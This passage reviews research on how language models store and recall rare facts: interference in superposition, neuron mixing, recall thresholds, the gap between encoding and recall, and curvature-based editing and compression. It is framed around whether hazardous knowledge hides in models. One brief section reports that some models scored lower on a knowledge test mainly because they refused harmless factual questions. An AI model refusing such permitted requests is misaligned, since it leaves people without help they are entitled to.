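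A smaller share of the layer could harm a rare feature more than a stricter threshold would. If interference raises the network's loss by an amount proportional to *p*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ for each feature, the division that minimizes the total makes *h* proportional to the square root of frequency. A feature a hundred times rarer than average would then have a tenth of the average share and ten times the variance, giving a standard deviation of about 0.37. This would be the kind of noisy storage step 3 describes.

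However, this extrapolates far beyond the experiments. In the example Guo and colleagues examine most closely, ε is 0.2. The most frequent feature appears about five times as often as the average one, but the rarest is only a fifth less frequent than average. For English words, ε is close to 1, and the most common of 10,000 words appears roughly 10,000 times as often as the rarest. Formally, the theory requires even smaller differences in frequency than those in the experiment. Guo and colleagues call the theory an ansatz (an assumed form of solution) and rely on it only for the direction of the trends.

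The theory also assumes that each feature's overlaps are spread over the others regardless of their frequency. Guo and colleagues note that trained networks don't quite fit this assumption, because frequent features tend to have small, nearly equal overlaps with one another. Rare features may therefore overlap mainly with other rare features. If the feature with an *h* of 0.05 overlapped only with features half as frequent as average, the variance of its interference would fall back to 0.013, the same as for a typical feature. A rare feature can overlap heavily with others and still be easy to read if those others are usually inactive.

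### Telling interference from a rare connection

Overlap also affects the connections between features in different layers. Suppose a network has learned that "about viruses" should make the word "vaccine" more likely. If the virus direction overlaps with others, the same weights will also connect unrelated features to "vaccine". Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they describe as very preliminary. They trained two copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each from a different random starting point. The useful connections were similar in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated.

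To separate real connections from interference, they measured how much the average loss rises when a connection is removed. In one test, they counted a connection as real if the rise was above 0.0001. This works well for common features but would misclassify many rare ones. A connection that reduces loss by 1 on one input in a million lowers the average loss by only 0.000001, so it would count as interference. One of the less computationally demanding methods they propose for large models has the same weakness, because it treats connections that are often active as more likely to be real.

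Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study the question in a one-layer language model. They score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps or harms. They also recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, many connections went unused over millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) because the features at their two ends were never active together. Anthropic had suggested that these were interference weights, but a connection needed only for a very rare procedure could also stay unused for that long. Removing all such connections to get a cleaner picture of the model might therefore remove the part that matters most for safety.

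### Interference can help

The toy networks described so far had independent features. In real text, features are correlated, so interference from a related feature can be useful evidence that a feature is present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of toy network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, apart from function words such as "the", appeared in a passage. The network placed related words near each other, so "December" in a passage raised the readout for "Christmas". But when a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

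This arrangement allows smaller weights. To store each word separately and filter out the interference, a network needs a direction of length about one for every word, so the total squared length is close to the number of words. If the network relies on correlations instead, the total can be as low as the number of dimensions. Networks were more likely to rely on correlations when the layer had very few dimensions or when they were trained with *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights.

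Prieto and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each word's presence the network could reproduce. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, which are less frequent features, the figure was above 50% in real passages but close to zero when the word was the only one in the input. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words helped the network reproduce that word's presence more accurately. The threshold suppressed false alarms in similar passages that didn't mention the band.

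A bare prompt gives the worst reading for "Beatles", whereas in the earlier example with French, money and viruses, the virus readout was perfect when nothing else was present. If hazardous features behaved like "Beatles", an evaluator who asked a short question without context might get a much weaker response than someone who first filled the prompt with related technical material. Part of step 3 would still hold, because the network would not store the feature well on its own, but the feature would work only because of interference.

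The experiment compares words of different frequencies, but only among the 10,000 most frequent. In a network with 800 dimensions, a simple linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to a standard of 50%. Another 4,073 reached that standard only with a non-linear readout. The remaining 5,400 or so were in neither group, presumably because most were stored too poorly. "Beatles" is not a rare word, and the name of an obscure toxin probably wouldn't have made the list. The network also has few chances to learn which other features a very rare feature occurs with.

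### The dispute over mixed neurons

A different challenge is that people who study individual neurons in large language models have found less mixing than the theory of superposition led them to expect. Neurons are the units inside each layer that respond to some inputs and not others. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. He thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that gradually extend to neighbouring concepts. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

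The essay has drawn much criticism. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models is understood.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where it fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

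inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. That makes large models harder to study neuron by neuron, though it doesn't test whether each neuron has one job.

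Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute unrelated concepts in different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. These uses rarely if ever interfere, since few texts involve both. This is the kind of sharing that the two-feature calculation favours, and it could leave a specialised fact perfectly readable even though it is mixed with other knowledge.

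The main figures in these studies are averages over neurons, tokens or sampled cases, so they are weak evidence about rare features. A feature involved in one input in 100,000 could be badly mixed with others without noticeably changing a 1% collision rate or a 2.9% rise in loss. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off could also include many that matter only for rare subjects. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado mode", so an uncommon function can share a neuron with a common one.

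More basically, clean neurons don't rule out the interference that step 3 describes. Each neuron adds its output to the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, most of their output directions would have to overlap. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs much more compression and overlap everywhere would produce too much noise. The toy networks of Elhage and Guo have a narrow layer much like the residual stream, so their predictions could hold for the residual stream even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

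Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a direction has a fixed meaning, as both sides of this dispute often assume. He found one direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it to the activations. He also found two directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. He trained these directions to have such effects, so they may not resemble the features a model learns from ordinary text. If learned features behave the same way, the overlap between two features' directions would be a poor guide to how much one feature disturbs the other, whether the features are common or rare.

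## How well do language models store and recall rare facts?

Interference inside a layer matters for safety only if it changes what a model can do. Researchers have tested this more directly by counting the facts that language models retain and relating that count to model size and to how often each fact appeared in the training text. They used invented biographies, random strings, Wikipedia facts and scholarly references, so the results are about rare facts in general, not hazardous ones.

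### Bits per parameter

An experimenter who invents the facts knows exactly how much information those facts contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million imaginary people with random birth dates, universities and employers, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter (adjustable weight), across a wide range of sizes and designs. With 100 exposures per fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

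Allen-Zhu and Li suggest reading the 100-exposure figure as the rate for rare knowledge. However, all facts in a run were equally common, so the figure reflects short training rather than competition between rare and common facts. They came closer to testing such competition when they added seven parts of "junk" text to every part of useful text. Models that had seen each useful fact 100 times then stored a twentieth as much useful information, and even 1,000 exposures did not quite match what 100 had achieved without junk. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Models may therefore store a rare fact better if it comes from a recognisable source, such as a particular website.

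Later estimates of capacity vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, using random strings whose frequencies varied as much as those of words. Their models memorised the strings roughly in order of frequency, and larger models also memorised rarer ones.

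Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. When they tuned the training settings carefully and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times, the number of facts it could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width, up to about 50,000 facts. However, their parameter count leaves out the table that holds a vector for every entity, which grew along with the number of facts. Each random fact takes a fixed number of bits to store, so this table must have held a growing share of the information. They found similar scaling when some facts were more frequent than others, but even the rarest appeared in every training step, so the results reveal little about a fact that appears only ten times in training.

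### A threshold for rare facts

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in wording that varied from one appearance to the next. The models were from the open Pythia family and had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers counted a fact as memorised only if the model completed a sentence about the person with exactly the right answer.

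For a 70-million-parameter model and 320,000 biographies, accuracy depended on the share of training text that the biographies made up:

| Share of training text | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores 0.4%, so the model had learned nothing measurable at a share of 20% or less. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies rose even more abruptly, from near zero at a share of 30% to about 80% at 40%.

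Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the small model 16 times longer, until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. The model was large enough to store all 320,000 biographies. At about 46 bits each, they total 15 million bits, around a tenth of what the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most for its size. One bit spent on a fact that comes up with frequency *f* lowers the average loss by *f* bits. The same bit could instead go towards predicting web text, where the saving shrinks as the model grows, because a model picks up the most useful patterns first. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if *f* is larger than the saving on web text. If the web-text loss of a model with capacity *M* is *C* + *AM*^(−α), where *C*, *A* and α are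 constants, one more bit saves α*AM*^(−α−1). The threshold frequency for a fact is then

*f** ∝ 1/*M*^(α+1)

This is the all-or-nothing storage that rate-distortion theory predicts for unrelated facts under a logarithmic loss.

To test the formula, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and together made up 1% of the training text. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 the formula predicted. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts roughly 14 times rarer. The pattern was similar for real trivia in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, where larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects than smaller models did, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

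The sudden change appeared in the models' loss on the biographies as well as in exact-match accuracy. Exact matching can miss partial knowledge, such as the right birth year with the wrong day, but the loss would fall if a model assigned even slightly more probability to the right answer. The facts therefore seem to be absent below the threshold rather than stored noisily. This supports step 1 of the argument, that storage depends on loss contribution, but is evidence against the idea that a network keeps a faint copy of every rare fact.

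### Far below one per cent

Recall depends on how often each fact appears, so a threshold of 20 or 30% of all training text can be relevant even to a subject that makes up far less than 1%. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' total share at 20% but discarded some of them, so that the rest appeared more often. A 410-million-parameter model recalled 1.2% of the facts when trained on 800,000 biographies and 39.8% when trained on 720,000. In the second case, each biography made up only about 0.00003% of the text. By the same reasoning, a model of that size could learn ten biographies that together made up 0.0003%.

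At that threshold, a given biography appears about once in every 400 million tokens. If the measured exponent still held at a trillion parameters, the threshold would fall about 8,000-fold, to once in roughly 3 trillion tokens, or ten times in a training set of 30 trillion. That is a long extrapolation from models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. At a trillion parameters, learning a fact from ten exposures might be harder than finding room to store it.

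Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of exposures a model needs to memorise a string varies. In their 12-layer models, a string a thousand times rarer than another needed about 130 times fewer exposures. The models typically memorised rare strings later in training, when they had become better at memorising in general. After training on one set of strings, the largest one-layer model could memorise some new ones from a single exposure. However, these models were not trained on web text, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would store a fact after a single exposure.

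The threshold also depends on the kind of knowledge. Gu and colleagues taught a 70-million-parameter model to find the largest of 30 numbers, using examples that made up less than 0.01% of its training text. The model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after fewer than 3,500 different examples. The same short procedure solves every example, so storing it takes few bits and improves the model's predictions on all of them. A model might therefore learn a widely applicable laboratory technique even if few documents describe it.

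### Recalling scholarly references

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a more gradual pattern. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each reference against bibliographic databases, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but in 301 ratings by human reviewers, the service never passed a reference they judged fake.

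The main analysis covers 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted quality of a model's references is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀*P* + 0.46 log₁₀*S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. For climate change, the formula gives 0.26 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for a 405-billion-parameter one. For rural school dropout it gives 0.04 and 0.35. Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality and topic frequency another 18%, or 60% together. Training matters too, since models of the same size differed by up to 0.23.

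Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise, where the noise is interference from other concepts. A concept's signal is stronger the more often it appears in training, and the interference is weaker in larger models. A model recalls a concept when the signal exceeds the interference. This explanation is very close to step 3, but they present it as a model "rather than a derivation". It assumes three power laws that their data can't test individually, and they chose the sigmoid partly for convenience. Their data are consistent with this explanation, but other explanations could also fit.

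Sharp thresholds could produce the same smooth curve. If a topic contains many facts and each has its own threshold, the share of facts above threshold will rise gradually as models grow. Partly correct references are similarly ambiguous. Of nine political science references given by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. The model may have stored the whole reference noisily, or stored the title well and the date not at all.

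Topic frequency is also a poor guide to how often a single fact appears. According to the formula, a model ten times larger can do equally well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer publications, whereas the threshold in the biography experiments fell only 14-fold. But a model can score well on an obscure topic by naming its ten best-known papers. Smith and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the median citation count of correctly recalled papers only by a factor of about 2.2.

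*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models with 1,400 questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, about individual facts they can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and size explained 91% of the variance. The fit partly reflects how Li built the test. Li assigned questions to tiers based on which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Even frontier models correctly answered only about 22 to 28% of the questions in the most obscure tier, and Li attributes some of those answers to lucky or partly informed guesses.

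### Encoded but hard to recall

Calderon and colleagues applied their tests of encoding and recall to 13 models and 2,150 Wikipedia facts to see whether models lack facts or fail to recall them. In the encoding tests, but not the recall tests, models saw passages that did not contain the answer and had a median length of about 100 words. Facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages counted as rare, and those from the most-viewed fifth counted as popular.

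The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of all the facts. Without thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning before answering), they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. For Gemini 3 Pro, popular and rare facts compare as follows:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
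| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Of every 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode about 5 and had encoded about 35 others that it couldn't directly recall. Counting all 40 as missing knowledge would give about eight times the number of facts the model actually lacks.

These facts are not as rare as the obscure references on which models did poorly, which may explain the seemingly contradictory results. Even a little-read Wikipedia page belongs to a source that developers probably favour in training, and other sites copy or repeat much of its content. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, so a frontier model should have ample room for these facts. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond Wikipedia. A procedure described in three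 specialist papers could be well below the frequency at which a model encodes nearly every fact.

### Is hard recall a kind of noise?

Encoding and recall could be two cut-offs on a single scale of signal strength. A passage of 100 words activates many related features and may strengthen a faint signal enough for the model to produce the fact, while a short question strengthens it less. Prieto and colleagues saw something similar in a toy network that could reproduce "Beatles" only when related words were present. If language models work the same way, a fact that is encoded but hard to recall is stored noisily and needs a strong cue.

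Multiple-choice results don't rule out low-fidelity storage. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing an answer when a question reversed the order of the original text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder in a multiple-choice format, so the researchers conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. But choosing between four equally likely answers takes only 2 bits of information, while naming one out of a thousand takes about 10. A low-fidelity record could therefore be enough to recognize an answer but not to produce it.

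Thinking before answering provides better evidence that facts are often stored well. Models designed for thinking used it to recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with 5 to 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking also made correct answers more consistent, so the gain didn't come from more varied guesses. It can't supply information about an arbitrary name or date that the weights don't contain, so if a model reliably gives the right one after thinking, the weights must already have held enough information to identify it.

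For those recovered facts, the problem is reading them out. Interference could still be the cause, since thinking adds related words to the context and these might strengthen the signal. In that case, the storage would be accurate in terms of bits but noisy in terms of directions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys several causes of poor recall that don't involve interference. Training after the main phase can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions, and common methods of choosing the next word discard unlikely candidates, which may include the right one. Calderon and colleagues observed only answers, so their experiments can't show how much each cause contributes.

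Facts that a model still can't recall after thinking are harder to classify, and some may have left only a partial trace. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examines medical terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease. Before fine-tuning, the model had some knowledge of certain terms but couldn't reliably recall it when it always chose the most likely next word. After fine-tuning, it got all of those terms right, compared with 60% of the others. It also learned terms with strong prior traces sooner than those with moderate ones. These differences suggest that a model's knowledge of a fact can be a matter of degree, but they don't show whether the weak traces were incomplete records or complete ones that the model could rarely reach.

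### What changes as models grow

If storage has a sharp threshold, tests on small models give little warning of what larger models can recall. Recall of a fact could be at chance level in one model and almost perfect in the next size up. Gu and colleagues draw the same lesson for developers who use small models to choose training data. On the signal-to-noise account, performance should improve gradually, so a trend across several sizes could be used to forecast it. Improvement would be slow for the rarest topics. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.9 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, still some 20 times the size of the largest model they tested.

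Calderon and colleagues found that models also fail for different reasons as they grow. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, recall failures became more common, peaking at 40% of facts without thinking and 33% with it. The larger models had encoded many facts that the smaller ones lacked but failed to recall them, and a better prompt might bring them out. If this extended to hazardous knowledge, two models with the same low test score could pose different risks, because the larger one might contain more knowledge that an attacker could recover.

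In Li's results, the average gain from thinking was only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and vanished in the most obscure tier, as one would expect if the models had mostly not stored those facts. But the point at which it vanishes differs between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of questions in the second most obscure tier without thinking and 46.4% with it.

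Newer training methods don't seem to help small models store more facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear improvement over time at a given size. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, compared with an expected 1.29 if factual knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning. A small open model may therefore get much better at planning an experiment without learning more of the arbitrary details the experiment needs.

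Scores can also fall while knowledge stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of Li's questions, while Opus 4.8 answered only 61.9%. Li attributes such declines mainly to models refusing more often, even though the questions were about harmless facts. Refusals count as failures in this test.

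## Do rare facts sit in the weights that matter least on average?

Recall tests show whether a model can produce a fact, but not where in its weights the fact is stored. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues describe a common view that frequent patterns occupy a network's main directions and rare facts end up in "noisy residuals". If this is true of the weights, deleting those that matter least to the average loss should make a model forget rare facts first. Researchers have tried this on language models, almost always with harmless facts.

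### Flat on average, sharp for a few texts

*Curvature* measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from where training left them. Moving a small distance ε along a direction *d* in weight space raises a trained model's loss by roughly

½ε² *d*ᵀ*Hd*

where *H*, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The direction is sharp if *d*ᵀ*Hd* is large and flat if it is small.

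*H* is an average over texts, so a direction that few of them use, such as one that stores a rare fact, looks flat. It can look flatter than a direction that has low curvature but is used by every text. Suppose each of 1,000 texts relies on a direction that no other text uses, with a curvature of 50 for that text, and all of them share a grammar direction with a curvature of 1. Averaged over all the texts, each unshared direction has a curvature of 0.05, 20 times lower than the grammar direction's.

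Earlier studies had linked memorisation to sharp curvature because they measured one example at a time. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, pointed out that averaging over many examples reverses this, linking memorisation to flat curvature instead. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, put the size of the effect at about 1/*N* for a detail that only one of *N* training examples uses.

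Finding rare facts in flat directions would therefore confirm that they contribute little to the average loss, but not that interference has corrupted them.

### Ranking and deleting weight components

A typical weight matrix in a model with 7 billion parameters has about 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, or 44 million weights. Its Hessian would have about 2 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, therefore used an approximation called *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices. They applied it to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, in five steps:

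1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. At each weight matrix *W* in the feed-forward layers (the layers that contain the neurons), record the incoming activations *a* and the gradient *g*, which gives the sensitivity of the loss to each of the matrix's outputs.
2. Average the products of these numbers over all tokens to get *A* = E[*aa*ᵀ] and *G* = E[*gg*ᵀ].
3. Find the principal axes (eigenvectors) of both matrices. Each pair of a gradient axis *u*ᵢ and an activation axis *v*ⱼ defines one component of the weight matrix, with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues.
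4. Rewrite *W* as a sum of these components, where component *ij* has the coefficient *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, set the coefficients of the rest to zero and reassemble the matrix.

The edit changed two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. The procedure doesn't require a list of things to forget, but the choice of which layers to edit relied on known memorised passages.

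K-FAC can underestimate the curvature of components that serve rare facts. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) explains that K-FAC assumes activations and gradients are independent. Suppose a component serves a single fact, so that its activation and gradient are both 1 on a fraction *p* of tokens and both 0 otherwise. Its true average curvature is *p*, but K-FAC multiplies two separate averages, each equal to *p*, and gets *p*². For a fact used on one token in a thousand, the estimate is a thousand times too low. The edit may therefore delete specialised components that an exact ranking would have placed higher.

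### What OLMo-2 forgot

Merullo and colleagues prompted the model with the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. The edit reduced its success rate from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, the rate fell to 16.1%. A competing method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, left the rate on these quotations at 60%.

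Exact recitation is easy to disrupt. If an edited model still got each token right 95% of the time, it would recite 48 in a row only 9% of the time. But the quotation test required only eight tokens, which such a model would get right 66% of the time, so the edit did more than cause occasional errors.

Other abilities suffered much less:

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
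| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model kept 83% of its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when it had to answer from memory, and 95% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore mostly damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to recall it, rather than its ability to understand the question.

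Arithmetic complicates the idea that flat weights hold rare facts. Sums are common in text, yet the edit harmed arithmetic more than trivia. In one word problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or may need narrow, precise directions to calculate. Flat components therefore seem to include specialised mechanisms as well as rarely used facts.

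The most direct evidence about rarity comes from 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy fell by 78% for the relation ranked least frequent, which links companies to their chief executives. It changed by only a few points for those ranked most frequent, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. Merullo and colleagues based this ranking on how readily an earlier model, trained on different data, had formed a simple linear representation of each relation. That tends to go with frequency, but they did not count how often the facts appeared in OLMo-2's training data. The relations also differ in ways other than frequency. A chief executive could have almost any name and may change from year to year, while a country has only a few large cities. The result fits the averaging argument, but frequency may not explain the whole 78% drop.

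The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary documents. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means that it gave the right next token about 17% less probability on average (using the geometric mean). The deleted components therefore helped with ordinary prediction, though they mattered less than the others.

### Flat according to which data?

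Bernstein and colleagues repeated the experiment on small networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. When they kept only the first layer's 45 or so directions of highest curvature, the classifier performed almost as well as before on photographs but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, any cut that made the classifier forget the noise images damaged its performance on photographs just as much.

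In another experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled data, the sharpest directions near the end of the network favoured correctly labelled photographs over mislabelled ones. This separation weakened when they included the mislabelled photographs in the measurement. How flat a direction is therefore depends on the dataset used to measure it. The directions a model uses for virology would probably look much sharper if curvature were measured on virology papers instead of general web text.

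They also worked out when a useful feature becomes impossible to separate from memorised noise. In their linear model, each of *d* noise dimensions has a variance of 1, and a useful feature merges with the noise if its own variance is below

1 + √(*d*/(*n* − *r*))

where *n* is the number of training examples and *r* the number of useful features. With 100 noise dimensions and *n* − *r* = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A real feature with a variance of 1.2 would then mix with the noise, and an edit that removed the noise would remove some of the feature too. This is a plausible picture of what happens to some rare facts under the Goodfire edit: they are real knowledge, but too weak on average to stand out from accidents of the training data.

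### Compression does not hit rare facts first

Developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by deleting weights (*pruning*) or by storing them with fewer bits (*quantization*). If rare facts depend on the weights that matter least on average, one might expect compression to destroy those facts before popular ones.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They grouped the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, by the popularity of their subjects and calculated the share of its original accuracy that each model kept in each group. Under 4-bit quantization, each group's share stayed within about 5 percentage points of the share kept overall. Under a form of pruning that removes a fixed number of weights from every small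 block, the least popular group kept 23 to 40 points more than the overall share, while the most popular group kept 4 to 14 points less. Questions about popular subjects still had the highest absolute accuracy, except where compression had ruined accuracy in every group.

This is the opposite of the simple prediction, but guessing could explain much of it. Suppose a model answers 50% of popular questions and 10% of obscure ones correctly, and that 5 points of each score come from guesses that survive compression. If compression then destroys 80% of the real knowledge in both groups, the scores fall to 14% and 6%. The model keeps 28% of its original score on popular questions and 60% on obscure ones, although it lost the same share of knowledge in each group. PopQA includes questions about occupations and genres, where an informed guess can easily be right. On a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail,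 Wu and colleagues found a less consistent ordering of the groups. Both benchmarks also measure popularity rather than how often a fact appeared in training.

Rounding disturbs weights in many directions at once, and the damage to a fact depends on how sharply the loss rises along its direction on the texts that need it, not on how common those texts are. The averaging argument therefore predicts that compression will damage rare facts first only if the method concentrates its errors in directions where the average loss is flat. GPTQ, one of the quantization methods tested, does something like this by adjusting the weights to preserve each layer's outputs on sample text. But the 4-bit version showed no strong bias against unpopular facts, perhaps because the errors were too small.

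### When deleting weights helps

An older experiment seems to contradict the Goodfire result more directly. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, deleted parts of a model's weights and found that it answered more questions about rare facts correctly. Their method, LASER, breaks a matrix into components with a *singular value decomposition*,

*W* = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

where the singular value σᵢ is the strength of component *i*. It keeps the strongest components and deletes the rest, sometimes leaving only 1% of them.

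LASER raised accuracy on a set of Wikipedia facts from 13.1% to 24.0% when applied to a single matrix in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J's training data is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer. Accuracy improved most for facts that appeared in few documents. Since they did no further training, the model must already have held enough information to answer.

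Before the edit, GPT-J had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components instead, the model gave similar common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the strong and weak components produced different answers, which combined into a generic one. On this account, the model had stored the rare fact, but noise from other parts of the same matrix masked it. This is closer to step 3 of the argument than anything in the Goodfire experiment, though the conflict is between components of a weight matrix and not necessarily between overlapping feature directions in activation space.

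The results contradict each other partly because the two methods delete different components. LASER removes weak components, while the Goodfire edit removes flat ones, where the loss has little curvature. K-FAC estimates that curvature from the activations and gradients that pass through a matrix, not directly from a component's strength. LASER would therefore keep a strong component that the model needs for one fact in a million, while the Goodfire edit would remove it. The reverse could happen to a weak component that makes "the" more likely in many sentences.

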